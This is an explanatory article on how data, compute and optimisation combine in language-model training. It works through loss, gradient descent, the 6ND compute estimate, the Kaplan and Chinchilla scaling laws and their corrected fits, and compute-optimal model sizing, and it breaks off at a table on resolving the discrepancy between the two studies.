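# Data, Compute and Optimisation in Training Machine-Learning Models

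## How training turns data and compute into a model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts the parameters at random values. It then runs the model on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps, often hundreds of thousands of times. Training therefore has three inputs: the data that supply the examples, the computation needed to process them, and the optimisation procedure that uses the errors to change the parameters. The three can partly substitute for one another, and much of the research on large models measures how much of one can replace a given amount of another. Most of those measurements come from language models, whose basic training task is to predict what comes next in a text.

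### Prediction and loss

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Some are whole words and others are fragments. Before training, a program called the tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early study of how loss depends on scale, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its collection of web pages held about 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. Vocabularies have since grown. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the model of that name, reports a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens.

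At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. The penalty for that prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The average penalty over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss.

Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or 4 in this example. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8.

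A model with enough parameters can reach low loss by memorising its training text, so developers keep some data out of training and measure loss on that. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million of their 23 billion tokens, and also tested on books and Wikipedia. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the company's main gauge of pretraining progress is still perplexity on held-out data, currently taken from its own codebase. On that set the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5, far lower than one would expect on ordinary prose, presumably because code is so repetitive.

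Losses are hard to compare across models with different tokenisers. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 200, but one tokeniser cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, the losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that OpenAI's own series may not correct for the new tokeniser introduced with GPT-4o.

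### One step of gradient descent

A toy example has a language with two tokens, A and B, and a model with one parameter, w. The model assigns A the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w), which is between 0 and 1 for any w, and assigns B the probability 1 − p.

Start at w = 0, so that p = 0.5. The next token in the data turns out to be A, and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The gradient is the slope of the loss: how fast the loss changes as w rises. For this model the gradient is p − 1 whenever the token is A, which here makes −0.5. The minus sign means that raising w would lower the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser in common use, applies this rule:

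new w = old w − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 1, w moves from 0 to 0.5. The model now gives A a probability of 0.622, and its loss on the same token would be 0.474.

Now suppose the next token is B. The model gave B a probability of only 0.378, so the loss is 0.974. The gradient for a B is p, or 0.622, and the update moves w back to −0.122, past where it started. The gradient from one token is a noisy estimate of the gradient for the language as a whole (hence "stochastic"), so developers average the gradient over a batch. If a batch holds seven As and three Bs, the average gradient at w = 0 is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. One step takes w to 0.2, and the average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.658.

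The learning rate matters a lot even in this tiny case. At a rate of 20, the same batch would move w to 4, where the model gives A a probability of 0.98 and the loss rises to 1.22. At a sensible rate, repeated steps settle at w = 0.847, where p = 0.7 and the gradient is zero.

The loss at that point is 0.611, and if As and Bs occur at random in a ratio of seven to three, no amount of training will lower it. Real text presumably has a minimum loss too, but nobody knows what it is. OpenAI acknowledges this as one of the weaknesses of perplexity as a measure of progress.

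Real models are trained the same way, except that the procedure computes a gradient for billions of parameters at once and usually applies a more elaborate update rule, such as Adam or Muon. The result is a compressed and imperfect copy of the patterns in the data. Its accuracy depends partly on the model's capacity and partly on how well the optimiser can "sculpt the data distribution into the weights" (the parameters), as *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) puts it.

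### Counting the computation

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or one multiplication. A short formula gives the approximate FLOP for a whole training run:

C = 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in floating-point operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. The 6 is the approximate number of floating-point operations per parameter when the model trains on one token.

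Nearly all the parameters of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, are entries in large matrices. In the forward computation, which runs from the input text to a prediction, the model multiplies each entry by a number and adds the product to a running total. These two operations amount to 2 FLOP per parameter.

The backward computation runs from the loss to the first layer and finds the gradients. At each layer it computes the gradient with respect to the layer's parameters, which the optimiser uses to update them, and the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs, which is needed to compute the previous layer's gradients. Each of these takes a matrix multiplication as big as the forward one, so the backward computation takes 4 FLOP per parameter, and the forward and backward computations together take 6. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of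 the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, goes through the same count matrix by matrix.

Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, checked the two-to-one ratio by profiling small networks. They found a ratio close to 2 in deep networks with large batches. The exceptions matched theory. The first layer needs only half the backward work because no layer precedes it, and with very small batches the update takes up a noticeable share of the compute, so the ratio can reach 3. Their profiler miscounted some operations, so the derivation is probably more reliable than the measurement.

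In a large run, updating the parameters takes very little of the compute. For each batch, SGD needs 2 FLOP per parameter and Adam about 18. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of about 524,000 tokens, for which the forward and backward computations take about 3.1 million FLOP per parameter. Switching from SGD to Adam therefore has almost no effect on C, though it may affect the loss.

Here is the formula at work. A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, needs

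6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Suppose the developer has 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. *Resource Accounting for Transformer Models*, a set of notes on a Stanford course, gives about this speed for Nvidia's H100. Chips never sustain their peak, because they sometimes have to wait for data from memory or from one another. At 40% utilisation the cluster delivers 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and the run takes 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours.

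The 40% utilisation is an assumption, and the training time depends on it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests 30% as a default for large language models, which would lengthen the run to 56 hours. Utilisation varies widely between real runs. Among the cases the paper lists, GPT-3's training ran at 25% and Google's LaMDA's at 56.5%. Epoch also uses the calculation in reverse. When a developer has published the number of chips and the training time but not the size of the model, Epoch estimates C as time × chips × peak speed × utilisation.

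The formula also shows why model size and data compete. With C fixed, a developer who doubles N must halve D.

### Where the formula fails

The largest errors occur with models that use only some of their parameters on each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. In the sparse layers of Microsoft AI's model, the router picks 8 experts out of 512. Only 34.7 billion of the model's 962 billion parameters are active for any one token, and only the active parameters use FLOP. Setting N to the active count gives about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main pretraining phase of 30 trillion tokens. Using the total count instead would give 1.7 × 10²⁶, an overestimate by a factor of 28.

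Parameter counts can also mislead in smaller ways. The embedding table, which converts each incoming token into a list of numbers, is a look-up and needs essentially no arithmetic, so Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N. This hardly matters in a large model, but in one of their smallest, with two layers and a width of 128, the table held about 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the network about 0.4 million. For image models with convolutional layers, the parameter count understates compute, because these models use each parameter at many positions in the picture and so perform far more than 2 FLOP with it.

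The 6ND estimate leaves out part of the computation in attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the earlier ones in its context. This part involves no parameters, and it grows with the length of the context. How To Scale Your Model puts the extra computation at T/(8d) of the rest, where T is the context length in tokens and d is the width of the model. For a width of 8,192, a context of 1,024 tokens adds under 2%, while one of 65,536 tokens doubles the total. Developers have found ways to avoid some of this extra computation. Microsoft AI, for instance, limits five of every six attention layers to the previous 512 tokens.

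A run can also use more than 6ND FLOP because memory is limited. The backward computation needs the intermediate results of the forward one, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. In the textbook's example, a 64-layer model with 4 million tokens per batch would need 84 terabytes. Developers often discard most of these results and recompute them when needed. Repeating the entire forward computation would raise the compute from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

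Even an exact count of FLOP would not determine how long a run takes or what it costs. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) describes the compute in such formulas as "logical compute", an abstraction that leaves out many details of how machines carry out the work. Microsoft AI, for example, compared its model's layout, which alternates sparse expert layers with dense ones, with a design that had experts in every layer. To match that design, the alternating layout would have needed 3% more FLOP but only 82% of the training time.

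### Pretraining, post-training and the word "algorithm"

Everything so far describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. Given a question, it continues the text as it would any other. Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, and the updates make successful attempts more likely.

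Microsoft AI's model went through both, with an intermediate phase of 3.55 trillion tokens that put more weight on science, mathematics and code. The team then used thousands of steps of reinforcement learning to train specialist versions for scientific reasoning, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into one model.

Pachocki says that pretraining creates a model's capabilities and the later methods draw them out. But he questioned whether pretraining and reinforcement learning should count as separate stages at all, in an interview reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*. Loss does not track the two equally well. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, greatly increases what the model can do but, as OpenAI acknowledges,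 does not change its perplexity.

Optimisation, in the strict sense, is the procedure that updates the parameters, which involves the gradient, the update rule, the learning rate and the batch size. "Algorithms" is a much broader term that usually also covers the architecture and the rest of the training recipe, and sometimes the selection of data. Writers who describe AI progress as the product of data, compute and algorithms (the "AI triad") use the broad sense, as does Pachocki when he writes of algorithmic research on pretraining. In this sense, Microsoft AI's choice of alternating layers was an algorithmic improvement, even though it changed the model's layout and not the update rule. When someone reports that better algorithms have halved the compute needed to reach a given loss, the saving may therefore have come entirely, partly or not at all from the optimiser.

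## How prediction error falls as models and datasets grow

To say that an improvement halves the compute needed for a given loss, one must first know how loss depends on compute. Over a very wide range the dependence is regular. As models and datasets grow, loss falls roughly as a power law, which has the form

loss = constant × size^(−exponent)

A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors. The exponent determines how steep the line is. A developer can fit the line to small, cheap training runs and extend it to estimate the result of an expensive one. Researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law.

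### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported an early and unusually broad set of measurements in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they drew random subsets of a large dataset, each about twice as big as the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. On every subset they searched for the model size that did best on held-out data. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

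In all four areas the best results fell on straight lines, but the slopes differed widely. The exponent was 0.0656 for predicting the next word, about 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech and 0.31 for the share of images that a model misclassified. Halving the error takes about 9 times as much data with an exponent of 0.31, and about 39,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.0656. Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why theirs were so much lower.

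Changing the network moved the line relating error to dataset size up or down but barely changed its slope. Two different recurrent networks (the type that transformers later replaced) had almost identical slopes. A deeper version of one of them was about 1.5% less accurate, but extra data improved it by the same proportion. In models that predicted text one character at a time, switching from SGD to Adam also did little more than shift the line.

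The straight part of the error curve covers only a middle range of dataset sizes. Image models with fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object did no better than guessing. With enough data, a model can also reach the limit of its capacity. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million parameters at around 860 hours. Hestness and colleagues also expected error to level off eventually at a minimum set by the unpredictability of the data, but none of their real tasks reached it.

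Kaplan and colleagues extended the measurements to transformers and varied both model size, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and dataset size, from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss followed a power law in each input when the other inputs were not limiting performance, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95, doubling the data by 0.94 and doubling the compute by 0.97. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, which changed by only a few percent when the ratio of width to depth varied 40-fold.

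Kaplan and colleagues' formula for data was L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095. It has no minimum loss, so the predicted loss approaches zero as the dataset grows, though they noted that the real curve must flatten before then. Leaving out a minimum caused little error within the range they studied. But at 30 trillion tokens, the amount in Microsoft AI's main pretraining phase, the formula gives a loss of 1.06, far below the minimum that later work estimated for broadly similar text.

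### A formula with a minimum

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the minimum in. They trained over 400 language models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Apart from N and D, the symbols on the right are constants the researchers estimated from the runs. The formula is often called Chinchilla's, after the model the team trained to test its conclusions.

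E is the irreducible loss, the average loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. In the toy language of As and Bs it was 0.611. E depends on the text and the tokeniser, so a value from one study does not carry over to another. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, since even the best possible values of N parameters cannot capture every pattern in the text. B/D^β is the extra loss from taking a limited number of steps on a limited sample, so that the optimiser does not reach those best values. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed a single pass through the data.

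The constants published in the original paper turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the runs from a chart in that paper, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. They excluded five outliers and refitted the same formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new fit |
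|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

Rounding caused part of the problem. The paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give it as 0.2849. Because D is so large, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The larger fault was in the fitting. A minimisation program adjusts the five constants to reduce the mismatch between the formula and the runs, and it stops when further improvements are negligible. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the mismatch over several hundred runs instead of adding it up. This made each improvement several hundred times smaller, so the program stopped too early. One of the paper's lead authors has confirmed this. The same fault explains the paper's implausibly narrow error margins, which would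 have required about 600,000 training runs.

Halving the data term takes 6.7 times as much data with the corrected β, rather than the roughly 11 times implied by the original value of 0.2849. The correction also removed a conflict between the formula and the paper's own advice on model size.

### What a doubling buys

Take the run from the earlier compute example, with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives

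L = 1.817 + 0.160 + 0.085 = 2.062.

Doubling the data multiplies the last term by 2^(−0.3658), or 0.776, so the term falls by about 22%, from 0.085 to 0.066. This lowers the total loss by 0.019, a little under 1%.

Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.3658), or 6.65, times as much data, for example 6.7 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion. Halving it again takes another factor of 6.65, to 44 trillion tokens, and reduces prediction error by half as much as the first halving.

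If the developer instead lowers the loss in steps of 0.02 using data alone, the first step multiplies the dataset by 2.1, the second by 2.7 and the third by 5.0, bringing it to 28 trillion tokens. A fourth step would multiply it by 80. A fifth is impossible, because less than 0.02 of the data term would remain.

To keep lowering the loss at a steady rate, developers therefore have to multiply their inputs rather than add a fixed amount each time. Adding a trillion training tokens lowers the loss by 0.019 for a developer who starts with one trillion, but by only about 0.0003 for one who starts with 28 trillion.

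More data does not reduce the 0.160 that comes from the size of the model. Halving that term takes about 7.3 times as many parameters. Halving both terms takes 6.65 × 7.3, or about 49, times the compute and lowers the loss by 6%, to 1.94. A reduction of a few percent can matter a great deal. The losses that OpenAI gave for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on its own codebase, for example, differ by only 8%.

### How a fit can mislead

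Leaving out the irreducible loss is probably the easiest mistake to make. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that it can lower the estimated exponent by more than half. This may account for much of the gap between the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found for data and the 0.366 of the corrected formula. With the model-size term in the corrected formula set to zero, the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is about 0.07 at 10 billion tokens, fairly near Kaplan's figure, and under 0.02 at 1 trillion. The plot is a gentle curve that looks like a straight line when a study covers too narrow a range of dataset sizes.

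Including E creates a different problem because nobody can observe it. Its value comes from extending the curve to a model of unlimited size with unlimited data. The original and corrected fits used largely the same runs but gave values of 1.69 and 1.82, a difference larger than the entire data term in the example above. Forecasts of how much further loss can fall should therefore carry wide margins.

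The fitting method also affects how well the formula predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues used a penalty called the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that a few odd runs do not dominate. When they made the penalty more sensitive to large errors, the formula fitted the small runs too closely and predicted the larger ones badly. They started the minimisation from a grid of 4,500 combinations of constants, because a single start can end in a poor solution.

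Poor tuning can make a scaling law appear to break. When Hestness and colleagues reached 10% of their word dataset, their models began to do worse than the line predicted, so they searched harder for good settings. Better batch sizes and learning rates brought the models back to the line or just above it. If they had kept the old settings, they would have reported a tuning failure as diminishing returns to data.

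The learning rate causes a subtler error. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, which reduces the loss. Halfway through a long run, the rate has not yet fallen fully, so the loss measured there is higher than a run planned for half the length would reach. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that Kaplan's team had relied on such measurements and that this contributed to its advice to favour model size over data.

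Even a carefully fitted formula can have the wrong shape. Hoffmann and colleagues took the lowest loss they had reached at each level of compute and fitted separate lines to the lower, middle and upper thirds of these points. The lines gave different projections for large models, which showed that the trend was curved. Hoffmann and colleagues did not account for this curvature in their main analysis.

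Barkeshli and colleagues go further and recommend abandoning the three-term formula, because it often fitted their runs much worse than a small neural network they trained to predict loss from N and D. Such a flexible method works well between measured runs, but there is less reason to trust it for a model a thousand times larger than any in the data. *Predictable Scale (Part II)* instead proposes a new explicit formula, Farseer, and reports that it fits and extrapolates better than Chinchilla's.

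This casts little doubt on the basic pattern within the measured range. Barkeshli and colleagues also tried exponential curves, which flatten much sooner than power laws. When they varied the data, the squared error of the power-law fits was 50 to 100 times smaller than that of the exponential fits.

### Why power laws?

If researchers knew what sets the exponents, they could judge whether better methods or better data might raise them. Even a small increase would help a lot, because the exponent determines how much the inputs must grow for a given reduction in error.

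Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer an explanation for the data exponent. Their central idea is that a model with more training text can make use of words further back in its context. The argument needs two measurements of the text:

- The next token becomes easier to guess as the context gets longer. After n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its minimum by an amount that shrinks as n^(−γ).
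- Tokens that are far apart are only weakly related. The correlation between tokens n places apart shrinks as n^(−κ). (The paper's own letter is β, which already has another meaning in the three-term formula.)

A model can learn a correlation only if it stands out from chance. In a sample of D tokens, chance correlations have a size of about D^(−1/2). Setting n^(−κ) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the greatest distance at which the text is informative, which grows as D^(1/(2κ)). Putting this distance into the first measurement gives the result:

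excess loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2κ))

Suppose, just to keep the arithmetic easy, that γ is 0.3 and κ is 1. A hundred times as much text then extends the useful context tenfold, which halves the excess loss, so the excess loss is proportional to the amount of text raised to the power −0.15.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the theory on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They estimated γ at 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. They trained several kinds of transformer from scratch and found slopes close to the predicted ones, especially when the models had long contexts. They adjusted nothing to make the slopes agree. The theory also implies that the learning curves for predictions from short and long contexts should coincide after rescaling, and they roughly did.

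Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained transformers, because long sequences are too varied to count, so γ is not quite a statistic of the text alone. The estimate is more credible because different architectures gave consistent values. They also assume that a model quickly learns nearly everything within its useful context, which they expect to fail for shallow networks. Both datasets are tiny by current standards, and the theory covers only the case where data is the limiting factor.

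Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether loss can fall as a power law when the data contain no power laws. They built a graph of about 8,000 points, joined at random by about 50,000 links, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict each next point in random walks along the links. Nothing in this setting follows a power law, since all the points have similar numbers of links and the influence of a walk's earlier positions fades exponentially. The loss still fell as a power law, with average exponents of 0.75 for dataset size and 1.03 for model size.

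The result shows that power laws in loss do not always come from power laws in the data. It does not refute the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, because the walker's next step depends only on its present position, so a longer context does not help. The model improves by estimating the probability of each step more accurately. Even simple counting would do this, with an error that shrinks as 1/D. Cagnetta and colleagues allow for this kind of error but assume that it is the smaller part in natural language. At least two mechanisms can therefore produce the same straight line, so the line alone is not enough to identify the mechanism.

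Another of Barkeshli's experiments is harder to reconcile with that theory. The team trained models on ordinary web text and then on increasingly simple imitations of it, ending with text in which each token depended only on the one before. The model-size exponent changed steadily, but the data exponent stayed near 0.5. If how far correlations extend sets the data exponent, that exponent should have changed too. Perhaps the small models and contexts of about 100 tokens hid the effect.

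Zipf's law, a much older finding, may also explain why error falls as a power law. It states that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, proves that this kind of distribution leads to a scaling law under certain broad assumptions. Because there are so many rare words, new ones keep appearing as a text grows, at a rate that falls as a power law (Heaps' law). If new items bring new information, the unpredictable content of a text also contains a part that grows as a power of its length (Hilberg's hypothesis). A model trained on more text then makes smaller prediction errors, and this decline also follows a power law.

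In a toy example, each token consists of a number and a yes-or-no fact about it. The first time a number appears, the model has to guess the fact, and after that it can recall it. Common numbers soon stop causing errors, but rare ones keep appearing for the first time, so some errors continue.

For this toy language, the exponents follow from the growth rate in Hilberg's hypothesis. That rate is about 0.8 in measurements of real text, which gives exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. These predictions fall between the values Kaplan and colleagues found (0.095 and 0.076) and those from the corrected Chinchilla fit (0.366 and 0.348). The toy language also implies that the data exponent should be smaller than the parameter exponent. Hoffmann's original Chinchilla fit agreed with this. The corrected fit reverses the order, but its two exponents are too close together to show which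 is smaller. Dębowski concedes that published exponents vary too widely for such derivations to explain them fully.

Yizhou Liu of MIT proposes a cause in the network instead of the text. A language model has to represent many more features than its layers have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that this interference adds a loss proportional to 1/width. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width. The loss from interference then falls with an exponent of one third in N, close to the 0.348 of the corrected fit. Liu's explanation could be right about model size even if one of the others is right about data.

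Dębowski notes that nobody seems to have derived the exponent for compute. In practice, this exponent depends on how a developer divides compute between a larger model and more data.

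## Dividing a compute budget between model size and data

Since C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more training data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* compares a model's capacity to a telescope's aperture and the length of training to its exposure time. A small aperture with a long exposure can give as good an image as a large aperture with a short one.

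Trading model size against data only works up to a point. The budget of 6 × 10²² FLOP from the earlier example can train a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, one with 1 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.06 for the 10-billion-parameter model, 2.21 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 2.09 for the 100-billion-parameter model. The size with the lowest loss, which researchers call compute-optimal, is between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters.

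### Deriving the best split

Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N rises, the model-size term falls and the data term grows. The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to N is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back gives a simple condition:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

In the corrected fit, α and β are almost equal (0.348 and 0.366), so at the best split, limited model size and limited data add about the same amount to the loss. If one adds much more than the other, the developer has put too little of the compute budget into that input, whether model size or data.

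Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponents add up to 1, as they must if N × D is to equal C/6. It may look odd that β, the data exponent, is on top in the formula for model size. But a high β means that a little extra data removes a lot of loss, which leaves more of the budget for parameters.

With the corrected constants, G is about 0.12 and the exponents are 0.51 for model size and 0.49 for data. For 6 × 10²² FLOP, the best model has 22.7 billion parameters and trains on 441 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 2.053, only 0.010 below that of the 10-billion-parameter model trained with the same budget.

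That is about 19 tokens per parameter, and the ratio falls by only about 6% for each tenfold increase in compute. The usual rule of thumb is therefore 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule C is 120N², so the best model size is roughly the square root of C/120.

Training a model that is moderately larger or smaller than the optimal size takes little extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives similar figures, 12% more at 0.6 times the optimal size and 19% more at 2.2 times. Developers can therefore choose a size within that range for other reasons. For example, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model 2.2 times the optimal size needs 45% fewer training steps, which helps a developer who has plenty of chips but little time.

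### Two answers to the same question

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the compute, a developer following this result would train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of about 0.5 for both, so the same increase in compute should make model size and data each grow about 3.2 times. For a thousandfold increase, Kaplan's exponents imply a model 155 times larger and 6.5 times as much data, while Hoffmann's imply that both grow about 32 times.

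Kaplan's team found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. They concluded that developers should train very large models and stop while the loss was still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Many developers followed this advice. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) were all trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, or 1.7, 1.1 and 0.5 tokens per parameter respectively.

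Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. The most direct was to hold compute fixed. At each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, they trained models of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. Loss at each budget fell and then rose as model size increased. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law relating the nine sizes to compute, which gave an exponent of 0.49. The same procedure gave 0.50 on C4, a collection of web text, and 0.53 on computer code.

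"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" based one of its estimates on whole training curves. The researchers trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each with four different training lengths, and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.50.

Their remaining method was to fit the three-term formula and minimise it, as above. With the original constants, it gave exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data. The small difference from the other methods' exponents has a large effect at scale. A compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need 94 trillion tokens by this method and 21 trillion by the training-curve method. The discrepancy came from the faulty fit described earlier. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the exponent for model size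 is 0.51, in line with the other two methods.

Hoffmann's team also tested the two recommendations directly at 10²¹ FLOP by training a 4.74-billion-parameter model, close to the size Kaplan's law recommended, and a 2.80-billion-parameter model, close to the size their own law recommended. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. The corrected formula predicts a difference of about 0.009, so Kaplan's recommendation was only slightly worse at that scale.

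### Gopher against Chinchilla

For the compute that DeepMind had spent on Gopher, Hoffmann's three methods recommended a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla. The corrected formula allows a comparison of the two:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
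| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted total loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher's extra parameters lower its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Chinchilla's, but training on fewer tokens raises it by 0.057, for a net difference of 0.026. Chinchilla also used 17% more compute as estimated by 6ND, although Hoffmann's more detailed count puts Gopher at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which nearly eliminates that difference. With exactly Gopher's 6ND, a 70-billion-parameter model would have seen 1.2 trillion tokens and reached a predicted loss of 1.978. The extra compute therefore explains only about 0.004 of the 0.026 difference in loss.

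The 1.3% difference in loss matters because a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute. The saving grows with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that by 2023, switching from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7.

Chinchilla also clearly outperformed Gopher in tests. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse in only four subjects. It averaged 65.1% against 54.4% on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, and scored 82.3% against 71.6% on RACE-h, a reading-comprehension test. Its perplexity on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103 was also lower, at 7.16 against 7.75, but Hoffmann and colleagues trusted this kind of comparison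 less because Chinchilla's training data, four times as large as Gopher's, was more likely to include the test passages.

Some of the improvement may have come from changes other than the split. Chinchilla also used a slightly different tokeniser and mix of data, and its developers replaced Adam with AdamW, a variant that they found lowered the loss. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale, so the evidence for the new exponents comes more from the hundreds of smaller runs. The prediction from those runs held up for Chinchilla, which used about 200 times the compute of the largest fixed-compute experiments.

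### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have been mostly wrong to blame the difference between their result and Kaplan's on Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which had the same length for every run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed the setup one piece at a time until the result matched Hoffmann's. The experiments used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and over 900 training runs on two collections of web text. The table shows the exponent for the best model size after each change.

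| Setup | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

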